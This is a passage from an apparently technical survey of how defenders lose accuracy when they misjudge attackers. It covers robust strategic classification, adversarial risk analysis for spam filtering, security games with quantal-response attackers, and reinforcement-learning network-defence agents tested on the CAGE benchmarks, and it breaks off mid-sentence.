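A defender who assumes, for safety, that features are easier to change than they probably are can end up rejecting qualified people, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show. Qualified people alter their features too, and the defender needs them to succeed. In the threshold example, assuming a reach of 3 puts the threshold at 8. If the true reach is 2, qualified people between 5 and 6 cannot reach it. Caution is still sensible where accepting an unqualified person is far worse than rejecting a qualified one, but both errors have equal weight in the theorems.

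Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) measured losses of this kind in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, using simulated people who respond to the classifier. In one experiment, the data lay on a curve and people could move only along it, but the defender assumed they could move freely. The resulting classifier was 52% accurate, much worse than the 89% achieved by a classifier that ignored manipulation altogether. A classifier that learned the shape of the curve was 98% accurate.

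Levanon and Rosenfeld also used data on members of a social network, half of them spammers. A standard classifier was 81% accurate when nobody altered their features and about 54% accurate when people did. An earlier algorithm by Hardt and colleagues allowed for manipulation but assumed a linear cost function. Levanon and Rosenfeld made the true cost a mixture of linear and quadratic terms. The algorithm was about 69% accurate when the quadratic part was close to zero, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50% as that part grew. A classifier trained on the correct mixture was about 80% accurate over most of the range. The regret was therefore as high as 30 percentage points, on real features but with simulated responses.

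### Minimising the worst case over a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld address this problem by planning for a range of costs. The defender chooses an uncertainty set, which gives each entry in the cost matrix a range that should contain the true value, and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk over that set. This minimax approach resembles the maximin strategy in a security game, except that the defender still uses what it knows about the attacker to limit which costs it considers.

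Suppose the reach in the threshold example could be anything from 2 to 4, with scores uniform from 0 to 10. A defender who guesses 2 and sets the threshold at 7 makes no errors if the guess is right, but has an error rate of 20% if the reach is 4. Setting the threshold at 8 keeps the error rate at or below 10% across the whole range, but raises it from zero to 10% if the reach is 2.

The approach cannot help with some data distributions. For example, if scores are uniform from 4 to 6 and the reach is between 1 and 3, every threshold has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

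When a classifier uses several features, the defender can also change their weights. In the two-feature example, reducing the weight on the feature with the lower manipulation cost from 1 to 0.2 cuts the reach from 5.10 to 1.41. An error about that feature's cost then matters much less, but the classifier also makes less use of any useful information the feature carries.

To find the minimax classifier, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the error rate with a smoother measure, a version of the hinge loss that penalises wrong decisions and narrow successes. For a person with features x and label y (+1 for qualified, −1 for unqualified), the loss is

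max{0, 1 − y(β·x + u‖β‖\*)}.

The second term in the inner brackets adds the full reach to everyone's score. It also makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that adding a penalty proportional to u‖β‖\* makes the problem convex, whatever the manipulation costs are, if the penalty's coefficient is at least the share of qualified people in the population. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights can also make the problem convex, but it has to grow as the lowest cost of changing a feature falls, and it may end up outweighing the rest of the objective.

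The algorithm then alternates between finding the costs in the set that are worst for the current classifier and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss under those costs. Finding the worst costs is quick because costs affect the loss only through one number, the reach. After T rounds, the gap between the classifier's worst-case loss and the best possible one is at most a constant times 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors in one version of the algorithm. Halving this bound takes about four times as many rounds. For the most common cost functions, the rate does not get worse as the number of features grows. Using a finite sample adds a separate error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

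The guarantee bounds the true error rate only by the lowest achievable worst-case hinge loss, which can be well above the lowest achievable error rate. The paper is entirely theoretical. The nearest test is a small one by Levanon and Rosenfeld, who used a similar minimax objective on two well-separated clusters of artificial data. The defender's cost estimate was four times too high, so with quadratic costs the defender assumed attackers could move only half as far as they really could. Trusting the estimate gave 74% accuracy, minimax planning over a range that included the true cost gave 91%, and knowing the true cost gave about 100%. Minimax planning thus recovered roughly two-thirds of the accuracy lost by trusting the estimate.

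This defender can deploy only one classifier. A defender who can deploy several in turn can learn from how people respond to each. *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) studies this case without assuming that people respond optimally. A Bayesian defender would instead weight each possible manipulation cost by its probability.

### If the true cost is outside the set

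The guarantee does not cover a true cost outside the uncertainty set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that, if the problem is smooth enough, performance gets worse gradually as the true cost moves away from the set.

The threshold example shows why smoothness has to exclude populations in which many people have the same score. With scores uniform from 0 to 10, a defender who plans for a reach between 1 and 3 sets the threshold at 7 and misclassifies at most 10% of people if the true reach is in that range. Beyond it, the error rate rises gradually, to 20% at a reach of 4 and 30% at 5. Suppose instead that all unqualified people are at 4.7, all qualified people are at 5.3, and the defender plans for a reach between 1.8 and 2.2. A threshold of 7 makes no errors anywhere in that range, but if the true reach is 2.4, every unqualified person gets in.

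Widening the set reduces this risk but makes the classifier more cautious. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set no larger than necessary, though this still requires the defender to know roughly how wrong the estimates could be.

The classifier itself can also push costs outside the uncertainty set. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) give an example from university admissions in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their two-stage model, the defender knows the costs in the first stage, and its choice of classifier determines the range of possible costs in the second. In experiments with artificial data and with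 data based on admissions statistics, a defender who allowed for this effect accepted some extra loss in the first stage but had a lower loss overall, partly because its choice made later manipulation more expensive. A defender with a fixed uncertainty set would miss that opportunity, though Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's guarantee still holds when costs change within the set.

### People who do not respond exactly

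The models so far assume that everyone knows the rule and moves exactly as far as necessary. A defender who has the costs right can still be wrong about this. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to infer a secret rule from examples of past decisions. The defender still designs the rule as if everyone knew it.

In their simulation, original scores followed a standard normal distribution, people above 0 were qualified, and people would raise their scores by up to 2 to be accepted. The threshold should therefore be about 2, and the 48% of people who start between 0 and 2 have to move up to it. When people had to estimate the rule from only a few examples, the error rate was about 50 percentage points higher than with a public rule. It was still about 30 points higher once they had seen 100 or more, even though their estimates were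 almost perfect. The optimal response is to move only as far as the threshold, so anyone who estimates it slightly too low stops just short and is rejected. Tiny errors in the estimate can therefore lead to the rejection of nearly half the population.

The increase was smaller on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, about 9 points with few examples and 4 with 4,096. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must raise the error rate if enough people's outcomes depend on whether they know the exact rule. There are many such people when a lot of scores lie just within reach of the threshold, as in the population with scores from 4 to 6.

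Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that exact responses are also unrealistic when the rule is public. If everyone responded exactly, scores would pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores in 2003 showed no such pattern at 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. Scores on New York's school exit exams did, but only because teachers adjusted marks, and the pattern disappeared after a grading reform.

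This matters most for defenders who regularly retrain on recent data. They hope to reach a stable point, a classifier that is already the best one for the data it produces. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for classifiers that apply a threshold to a single score, that stable points exist if everyone responds exactly or if nobody responds. If some but not all people never respond, and they are a random sample of the population, there are no stable points, and retraining makes the threshold swing back and forth indefinitely.

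In the original example, the threshold is 7 and the reach is 2, so everyone who responds and starts between 5 and 7 moves to 7. Suppose that 1% of people never respond. The only people left between 5 and 7 are then non-responders, all of them qualified and rejected. Retraining on these data lowers the threshold to 5, which would admit them without adding any errors if nobody moved in response. But people between 3 and 5 then move up to 5 and get in, and later retraining has to raise the threshold again.

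The damage here comes from retraining as if people's features would stay fixed; the mismatch itself does little harm. With scores uniform from 0 to 10, a defender who left the threshold at 7 would wrongly reject 0.2% of people, while one who lowered it to 5 would wrongly accept 19.8%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly misperceived rule. The errors follow a normal distribution, so the pile-up and the gap disappear and the population's response changes smoothly with the threshold. They prove that a stable point then exists, even if some people never respond. The large swings also subsided in their simulation of 100,000 people, although a stable classifier is not necessarily accurate.

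The defender can also misjudge the noisy model's own parameter, the standard deviation of people's errors. Jagadeesan and colleagues bound the resulting increase in the error rate by √(k|s² − t²| / min(s², t²)), where s is the true standard deviation, t the estimate and k the number of features. The bound holds for any population and shrinks to zero as the estimate improves. Theorem 3.1 shows that no such bound exists for misjudged costs when people respond exactly. But the bound is loose. With one feature and an estimate 10% too high, it allows an increase of 46 percentage points, and with ten features it allows any error rate. It also assumes that the defender knows the manipulation costs.

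## Computer simulations with deliberately wrong attacker parameters

A bound that holds for every population can be far from the loss a particular error causes on actual data. A simulation can measure that loss. The researcher designs a defence for an attacker with one set of parameters, tests it against an attacker with another set, and records how much worse the defence does. Regret is easy to calculate because the researcher writes the programs for both the attacker and the defender.

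Most of these simulations compare a defender that plans for a single set of attacker parameters with one that allows for uncertainty by planning for a range of them.

### Turning uncertainty about the attacker into a forecast

Adversarial risk analysis gives the unsure defender a procedure. Naveiro and three co-authors applied it to spam in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2019). Their filter builds on Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 filter, which adds up the probabilities of the original spam messages that the spammer's optimal edit would have turned into the received one. Naveiro and colleagues instead count every possible original, weighted by the probability that the spammer would have made the necessary edit. They estimate that probability as follows:

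1. Draw values for the spammer's gain from delivery, loss from getting caught, cost per edit and appetite for risk. For every permitted edit, also draw the chance of detection that the spammer believes in.
2. Work out which edit gives a spammer with those values the highest expected utility.
3. Repeat with new draws, for example 1,000 times.
4. Count how often each edit comes out best. Its share of the draws is the estimated action probability.

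Suppose a message arrives containing the word "meeting", and adding that word is the only change a spammer could have made. Among spam, the message has a probability of 4 in a million without "meeting" and 0.2 in a million with it. Among legitimate mail, the version with "meeting" has a probability of 1 in a million. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally bad. An ordinary filter delivers the message because 0.2 is less than 1.

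Suppose the simulated spammer adds "meeting" to the first version in 700 of 1,000 draws and leaves the second version alone in 100 of 1,000. The weighted total is 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.82. This is more than 1, so the filter blocks the message. A defender who treats the spammer's parameters as known would give the first version a weight of either 1 or 0. If a small error in the assumed belief makes a different word look like the spammer's best choice, the weight is 0 and the message gets through. Averaging over many possible spammers smooths out this jump, which is the same kind as in the two-target security game.

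The spammer's belief about detection is the hardest input to specify, because it depends on what the spammer thinks the filter will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring the belief on the filter's estimate of the probability that the edited message is spam, and adding a spread around it.

### The spam experiment

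Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only which of 54 words each email contained. The spammer could add at most one word to a message. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data, training on three-quarters of the emails and testing on the rest.

The real spammer gained 5 from a delivered message and lost 5 if caught, and each added word reduced the payoff by 0.5. The spammer was inclined to take risks, which the model represents with an exponential utility function. With these values, a spammer who thinks an unedited message has a 90% chance of being caught will add a word if it cuts that chance below 87%. If the chance starts at 50%, the word has to cut it below 36%.

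The defender had close estimates of these values. The assumed distributions for gain and loss were centred on the true value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the assumed cost of a word ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. The defender was seriously uncertain only about the spammer's belief about detection, and a setting called k, between 0.01 and 0.9, controlled the degree of uncertainty. For an edited message that the filter rates 50% likely to be spam, the lowest setting corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points and the highest to about 27.

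With k at 0.1 and both kinds of error counted equally, the filter was 91.9% accurate under attack, compared with 76.1% for ordinary naive Bayes. It missed 17.7% of spam, while naive Bayes missed 50%. It even did better than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Like the 2004 filter, it assigns a low probability to undisguised spam.

The results were similar when the spammer could add two words. Accuracy was 90.4% on the same emails, against 72.4% for naive Bayes. On emails from the energy company Enron, the figures were 82.4% and 53.4%, and on a linguistics mailing list they were 95.8% and 80.0%. Naive Bayes missed every spam message in both of these last two datasets.

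In all of these tests, the defender's distributions were centred on the real spammer's parameters, so the tests show that the method works when the attacker model is roughly right.

### A spammer with unexpected beliefs

Naveiro and colleagues then gave the spammer beliefs about detection that differed from the assumed ones. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic filter built as if the spammer's belief were known to equal the assumed value. In one version, they drew the spammer's actual belief from a beta distribution centred on the assumed value. Their own filter uses the same type of distribution, so this version could favour it. In another, they shifted the belief up or down by a random amount, with every amount up to some limit equally likely.

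The game-theoretic filter lost accuracy as the spammer's beliefs moved further from the assumed ones, and the filter that allowed for uncertainty was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 89% at every setting with the beta distribution and above 87% with the random shifts. These lower bounds are 3 to 5 percentage points below the 91.9% it achieved against the expected spammer, but well above the 76.1% of undefended naive Bayes.

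The ranking reversed when the spammer behaved almost exactly as expected. The game-theoretic filter and a filter that assumed little uncertainty then performed about equally well, and assuming more uncertainty reduced accuracy. A defender who spreads weight over many possible edits gives less weight to the one the spammer actually makes. The defender can therefore lose accuracy by overestimating the uncertainty as well as by underestimating it.

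The mismatch in this experiment was also fairly mild, because the spammer had the gains and costs the defender expected and used only edits the defender had considered. Misjudging the filter probably made the spammer less effective too, since it would often lead the spammer to pick a word that did little to disguise the message.

### The cost of considering more attacks

Planning for many possible attackers takes a lot of computation. To classify one message, the filter has to simulate the spammer's decision for every original that the message could have come from. There are about 18 quadrillion possible originals if the spammer can add or remove any of the 54 words, but at most 55 if the spammer can add only one word.

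Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling the originals. Using half of them roughly doubled the typical speed and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%, while using a tenth lowered it to 84.1%. Sampling makes longer lists of attacks practical, but defenders still have a reason to keep the list short. Any attack left off the list gets no weight, however wide the distributions over costs and beliefs are.

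Later work by the same group, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024), relies more heavily on sampling. It uses approximate Bayesian computation, which uses repeated simulation to approximate a calculation that is too hard to do exactly. The defender draws possible originals, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose altered versions resemble the input received. The classifier then bases its decision on the originals that remain. For large problems, the defender simulates the attacks during training instead, to avoid repeating the work for every input.

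### Unknown objectives in regression and security games

Some years earlier, *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) examined uncertainty about the attacker's objectives in regression, where a learner predicts a number from data that an adversary can partly control. The learner does not know exactly what the adversary wants, but has a prior distribution over the parameters of the adversary's goal. The paper gives conditions under which the game between them has a unique Bayesian equilibrium. Its experiments compare the learner's strategy in this equilibrium with the Nash strategy for a known adversary, a minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

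A Bayesian equilibrium is more demanding than adversarial risk analysis. In equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the adversary must anticipate what a learner with that prior will do. In adversarial risk analysis, only the defender needs the distributions, and the attacker may hold quite different beliefs. Equilibria are also harder to analyse. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) reports that earlier work had established that a unique equilibrium exists only for quadratic costs. For classifiers, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) proves that thresholds with few parameters are enough to describe every equilibrium, which makes the calculation manageable despite the enormous number of possible classifiers.

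In security games, the attacker observes the guarding probabilities, so the defender can avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011) put a continuous probability distribution on each target's value to the attacker. The probability that a target is attacked is then the probability that it offers the attacker the highest expected payoff, given the guarding probabilities.

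In the two-target game from earlier, allowing for uncertainty about the attacker's values about halves the defender's expected loss and hardly changes the schedule. The defender loses 10 from an unguarded hit on A and 2 from one on B. Suppose B is worth 4 to the attacker and A is worth between 5.4 and 6.6, with every value equally likely. A defender who plans for the average value, 6, guards A with probability 0.6. Half the time A is worth more than 6, so the attacker hits it and the defender loses 4.0. The rest of the time the attacker hits B and the defender loses 1.2, which makes the expected loss 2.6. A defender who uses the whole distribution guards A with probability 0.623. The attacker then never strictly prefers A, and the expected loss is 1.25.

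This protection ends just outside the range. If A is really worth 7, the attacker hits it and the defender loses about 3.8.

With many targets, the attack probabilities have no convenient formula, so Kiekintveld and colleagues approximated them. One method finds the best schedule against a sample of possible attackers. Another starts with no guards and repeatedly adds a little protection where it helps most. The solver used at Los Angeles airport could handle only about ten types of attacker. In the team's experiments, schedules based on only a few types were generally poor, and even approximate solutions for continuous distributions did much better. The model still assumes that the attacker comes from the distribution the defender planned for.

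### Planning for an attacker who makes mistakes

A defender can also be unsure how the attacker chooses. Quantal response is a choice rule under which better actions are more likely but mistakes occur. If target j gives the attacker an expected payoff of Uⱼ, the probability that the attacker chooses it is

P(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λUₙ)].

The rationality parameter, λ, controls how often the attacker makes mistakes. If λ is 0, the attacker picks a target at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to choose the best target.

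In the two-target game, with A worth 6 again, guarding A with probability 0.7 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1.8 from A and 2.8 from B. The attacker then chooses A 50% of the time if λ is 0, 27% if λ is 1, and 0.7% if λ is 5. At the standard solution, which guards A with probability 0.6, both targets give the attacker the same expected payoff, so the attacker chooses A half the time whatever λ is.

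Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove a general result about how much the defender loses by counting on favourable tie-breaking. Against a quantal attacker, the defender's payoff from the standard solution approaches the average over all the tied targets as λ grows without limit. The predicted payoff is therefore too high by the difference between the defender's payoff at the best tied target and that average. This follows because targets that are equally valuable to the attacker have equal terms in the formula, so the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the tied targets, and the probability of choosing anything else shrinks towards zero.

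In the two-target game, the actual loss is 2.6 instead of the predicted 1.2. A slight adjustment to the schedule helps only against an attacker who notices tiny differences. An attacker with λ = 2 still chooses A 49.5% of the time when the defender guards A with probability 0.601.

A defender who plans for an attacker with λ = 2 guards A with probability 0.74. The expected loss is 1.54 against that attacker and 1.48 against one who never makes mistakes. The schedule also tolerates errors in the attacker's payoffs, because an attacker who always picks the best target would switch to A only if A were worth more than about 11.4. So planning for the wrong kind of mistake can still protect the defender, as long as the plan moves away from the tie.

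### Decoys in a computer network

Rahman and colleagues tested this idea in simulated networks where the defender uses decoys, fake systems meant to trap intruders. The attacker knows how likely each machine is to have a decoy, but not where the decoys are. One network had 8 machines and the other had 16, all with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The larger network contained duplicates, such as three servers with the same flaw in a widely used logging library. The researchers calculated the payoffs for each network from two versions of a standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities, which gave them four games.

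In the 16-machine network, the harm from ties depended greatly on which version of the scale they used:

| | Version 3 scores | Version 2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tied targets | 5 | 9 |
| Defender's loss at the tied targets | 76.9 to 78.2 | 63.1 to 91.7 |
| Loss that the standard solution predicts | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Actual loss against quantal attackers | about 77.4 | about 80 |
| Gap | about 0.5 | about 17 |

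The attackers and the defender's method are the same in both columns. The gap is more than thirty times larger with the version 2 scores because some of the tied targets are much worse for the defender than others. With the version 3 scores, it makes little difference which of the five the attacker chooses.

To test errors in the assumed rationality, Rahman and colleagues used six values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and paired each value the defender might assume with each value the attacker might really have. The quantal strategy beat the standard solution in all 36 combinations for each game, 144 in total.

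In the 16-machine game with version 3 scores, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 and averaged 0.19, on losses of about 77. Both strategies put decoys on the same five machines, with almost the same probabilities. Placing decoys uniformly at random has a predicted loss of 97.75, so either optimised strategy reduces the loss by about a hundred times the average difference between the two.

The 144 wins are also much weaker evidence than 144 independent tests would be. They come from four games based on the same eight vulnerabilities. In each game, the quantal strategies are all compared with a single standard solution, which always has the same problem with ties, so a mix of wins and losses would be surprising. Rahman and colleagues did not test the robust equilibrium described earlier, which also avoids ties, so the results do not show that a defender needs a model of mistakes to get this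 benefit.

In the 8-machine game with version 3 scores, a defender who assumes a perfect attacker is not planning for the worst case, because a less precise attacker can do more damage. Even with the best strategy for that attacker, the defender's loss was 47.3 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1). The loss rose to 51.2 at λ = 0.5, then fell towards 48.9 as the attacker approached perfection. A nearly random attacker wastes many attacks, and the defender can steer a perfect one towards a less harmful target. An attacker in between doesn't reliably waste attacks or go where the defender steers it.

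### Attackers who do not follow the quantal formula

Rahman and colleagues also fixed the quantal strategy at λ = 2 and tested it against 18 attackers, many of which followed other choice rules. It did better than the standard solution against 12 of them, about as well against 2 and worse against 4.

It won when the attacker's errors followed a normal distribution instead of the assumed one. Its largest win in this set, 1.08, was against an attacker who considers any target within 0.5 of the best good enough and, among those, picks the one that hurts the defender most.

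The four losses were between 0.12 and 0.24. One was to an attacker who assumes that decoys are spread evenly and picks the best target on that basis. The other three were to attackers who usually choose the best target but sometimes pick at random. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the standard solution is preferable against a nearly flawless attacker, but its advantage seems to depend on how the attacker breaks a tie between targets. The attacker who assumes an even spread happens to hit the tied target that the standard solution assumes will be hit. The sizes of the other three losses also suggest this explanation. An attacker who picks at random a quarter of the time causes a loss of 0.18, three-quarters of 0.24. An equally capable attacker who broke the tie differently could turn these losses into wins.

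### The gains of 46% to 175%

The abstract of Rahman and colleagues' paper reports much more impressive gains, of 46% to 175%. These come from another experiment on the 16-machine network, in which they tried five values for each of five features of the game, such as the reward for trapping an attacker and the cost of decoys, making 25 configurations. In each one, they averaged the defender's payoff over attackers with four values of λ and expressed the quantal strategy's improvement as a percentage of the standard solution's payoff.

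These percentages are hard to reconcile with the results for the default game, where the average loss over the same range of λ was 77.44 for the standard solution and 77.25 for the quantal strategy, an improvement of about 0.25%. Even with the version 2 scores, where ties do the most harm, reducing the loss from about 80 to 65.5 is an improvement of about 18%. The values they tested for the reward for trapping an attacker include the default, yet the smallest gain they report for any of those values is 77%.

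Rahman and colleagues say they rescaled the payoffs separately in each configuration, which could explain the large percentages, because the same absolute improvement is a bigger share of a payoff closer to zero. But they do not report the underlying payoffs or reconcile the two sets of results. They describe the absolute margins as modest and treat consistency as the main finding. The small absolute differences are the safer guide to the default game, and the 17-point gap is better evidence than the percentages that ties can hurt the defender.

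### Errors centred on the truth

In all these simulations, the researchers choose the size and kind of the defender's error, and they usually centre it on the truth. Naveiro and colleagues made the spammer's beliefs vary around the value the defender assumed and centred the assumed gains and costs on the spammer's true values, so the defender was right on average. Rahman and colleagues varied the attacker's rationality and choice rule, but their attackers valued every machine as the defender assumed, apart from random noise that averaged to zero. None of the 144 comparisons includes the kind of payoff error that raised the loss from 1.2 to 4.0 in the two-target game.

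Centred errors favour a defender who plans for a range around the best estimate, because the truth is usually inside the range. Real estimates, however, can be wrong in the same direction every time. For example, a spammer who thinks nobody is filtering the mail sees no reason to add words and sends every message undisguised. Naveiro and colleagues' filter simulates a separate belief for each of the dozens of words the spammer could add, so at least one word looks worth adding in nearly every draw. The filter therefore gives undisguised spam very little weight and would probably let much of it through, even though ordinary naive Bayes would catch most of it. A larger k would not help much, since it scatters the simulated beliefs more widely without making the simulated spammer any more likely to hold the same mistaken belief about every message.

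## Network-defence agents tested against attackers they were not trained on

The spam filters and guard schedules discussed so far contain explicit estimates of the attacker's gains, costs or beliefs, which a researcher can change one at a time. A network-defence agent trained by reinforcement learning instead learns by practising against an attacker program, and what it learns is stored in the weights of a neural network, where individual assumptions are hard to isolate. Researchers therefore measure the effect of wrong assumptions by training the agent against one attacker and testing it against another.

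### The CAGE 2 network

Much of this work uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in automated network defence. The second, CAGE 2, simulates a company network of 13 machines in three sections: user computers, enterprise servers, and an operational section that contains the most important machine, the operational server. The attacker starts with control of one machine and tries to reach that server.

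The defender monitors the network automatically and can also take one action on one machine at each step. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the options:

- Analyse: check the machine for signs of compromise.
- Remove: throw the attacker off the machine, which fails if the attacker has gained full control of it.
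- Restore: reset the machine to a clean copy, which always works but disrupts the network and costs 1 point.
- Decoy: set up one of seven kinds of fake service, which blocks any attack aimed at it.

At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every compromised user computer, 1 for every compromised server and 10 if the attacker holds the operational server. The best possible score is zero. If two user computers stay compromised for 20 steps and the defender then restores both, it loses 4 points for the compromises (2 × 0.1 × 20) and 2 for the restores, for a score of −6.

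CAGE 2 has two scripted attackers. B-line is given the fastest route to the operational server and takes almost the same path every time. Meander is not given the route and searches each section of the network before moving to the next. Cardiff University's entry, one of the top two in the contest, had average scores of −13.76 against B-line and −16.60 against Meander over 100 steps.

### How a defender comes to rely on a script

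Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward in training. If the B-line attacker always passes through the same few machines, an agent can do well by placing decoys on those machines and neglecting the rest. It also gets no practice at recovering from situations that B-line never creates. These weaknesses don't lower its score until it faces a different attacker.

Cardiff's agent has another weak point, a hand-written rule that chooses between two experts, each trained against one of the scripts. King and colleagues tested the agent against slower versions of both scripts, which have a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn and otherwise behave as before. In the worst case, the agent's score was 1,982% worse, a loss roughly 20 times as large, because the rule misclassified the slow Meander as B-line and selected the wrong expert. The less capable attacker did more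 damage, as did the spammer who sent undisguised messages past the adversary-aware filter.

King and colleagues ran the same test on their own agent, a single policy trained against both scripts. Its loss halved against the slow B-line and was about the same or slightly lower against the slow Meander. They credit the agent's representation of the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and connections as edges, so it can learn how a machine's state relates to its neighbours'. Most earlier agents represent the network as a fixed list, in which each machine always has the same position.

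The comparison does not isolate that cause, because Cardiff's agent can also pick the wrong expert, which a single policy cannot do. The graph agent in this test was a version that still depends on the order of the machines, and its score fell to about −1,951 when King and colleagues shuffled that order. It therefore tolerated slow attackers without having learned a general understanding of the network. A single policy trained on both scripts with the ordinary list would show how much the graph contributes, but the test did not include one.

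### Swapping the two scripts

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, trained a graph-based agent against only one script and tested it against the other. They did not report how the same agent scored against the script it had trained on, so its results do not yield a shortfall or a regret. The nearest baseline in their paper is a pair of Cardiff agents, which they trained separately:

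| Tested against | Graph agent trained on the other script | Cardiff baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −15.93 (± 5.24) | −13.23 (± 4.24) | 2.70 |
| Meander | −20.76 (± 14.52) | −16.28 (± 3.82) | 4.48 |

The graph agent lost 20% more than the baseline against B-line and 28% more against Meander. Both differences are small compared with the spread of the graph agent's scores, especially against Meander, and they could be due to the agents' different designs.

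The graph agent did 4.83 points better when it trained on Meander and faced B-line than the other way round. Meander is also the harder opponent for the Cardiff agents, by 3.05 points, which leaves only 1.78 points of the gap that could be due to the training script. Training on Meander may help because its searching exposes the defender to more situations, including most of those B-line creates.

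The agent's design and the rest of its training seem to matter more than whether it trained against the attacker it faces. Another of Ramamurthy and Dhir's agents, trained against both scripted attackers on many different networks, scored −41.78 against B-line on the standard network. The agent that had not trained against B-line lost less than half as many points.

King and colleagues also trained agents against a single script. Against the script they had not trained on, these agents did about as well as a hierarchical agent of Cardiff's type had done in an earlier evaluation, so the graph gave no clear advantage. Even against Meander, the agent trained only on that script did slightly worse than one trained on both.

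Swapping the B-line and Meander scripts probably does little harm because both attack the same network with the same goal, and the defender can respond to both by cleaning the compromised machine before the attacker gets further. Changing the network can do far more harm. When Ramamurthy and Dhir kept the attackers the same but shuffled the order of the machines, the Cardiff agents' scores fell from −13.23 to −699.13 against B-line and from −16.28 to −520.54 against Meander. Their graph agent was unaffected.

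### A more destructive attacker

CAGE 4 is a much harsher test. Its network is larger, five defending agents each guard a part of it, and the score falls when simulated employees cannot work, when services are unreachable and when the attacker does direct damage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark using two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP, the graph-based entry from King and colleagues, finished fifth of 14 in the contest. H-MARL Expert is a hierarchical agent that assigns tasks to specialised sub-policies.

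The audit tested KEEP and H-MARL against the standard attacker and against one named Wrecker. Wrecker can take the same actions as the standard attacker, but it takes control of machines faster, spends more time doing damage and tends to return to machines it already controls. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Each defender faced both attackers on the same 100 scenarios, so the drops of about 928 and 706 points are like-for-like comparisons.

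Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against attackers between the two extremes. All but the standard one use Wrecker's action probabilities, and they differ in how strongly they prefer machines they already fully control:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, random choice of target | −317 |
| 4% of target weight on machines it controls | −325 |
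| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

The loss rises steadily, without the sudden jump seen in the two-target security game, so a defender who slightly underestimated this preference would lose slightly more than expected.

Most of the shortfall may arise because Wrecker is a more harmful attacker, which would lower any defender's score. Estimating the regret requires a defender trained for Wrecker. Rice and colleagues approximated one by continuing KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, which raised its average score by 26, 72 and 109 points. The best run recovered only 12% of the shortfall. The true regret could be larger, since an agent that starts from KEEP's learned behaviour may never find the best defence.

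Another of their experiments suggests that KEEP could have scored higher. They added a supervising rule that could see which machines were really compromised and ordered Restores accordingly. It improved KEEP's score by only 12.5 points against the standard attacker but by 625 against Wrecker. KEEP apparently leaves intrusions in place that barely lower its score against the attacker it trained on but lower it a great deal against Wrecker. A real defender does not have the rule's perfect information, so the 625 points do not measure regret.

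An unfamiliar attacker can be easier to defend against than a familiar one. The audit also ran KEEP against eight attackers from Trident, a framework for testing defenders, and KEEP did better against seven of them than against the standard attacker, with scores as good as −99. King and colleagues' slow scripts were also easier to defend against, so their graph agent's success against those scripts did not show that it could handle a more destructive attacker. KEEP, which is built on the same principle, lost about six times as much against such an attacker.

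### Training against a population of attackers

A defender can also practise against many attackers. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, tested this in a much simpler game, where an attacker and a defender compete for one resource over 100 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step holding the resource, loses 2 for seizing it and loses 1 for checking who holds it. Players see each other's moves only by checking or trying to seize the resource. If both try to seize it at once, the current owner keeps it.

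Suppose the attacker tries every fourth step. A defender who moves on the same steps never loses the resource, so it earns 100 points and spends 50, for a total of 50. An agent trained only against this attacker averaged 46.5. The next table shows approximately what the same four-step schedule would earn against slower attackers if both sides start in step:

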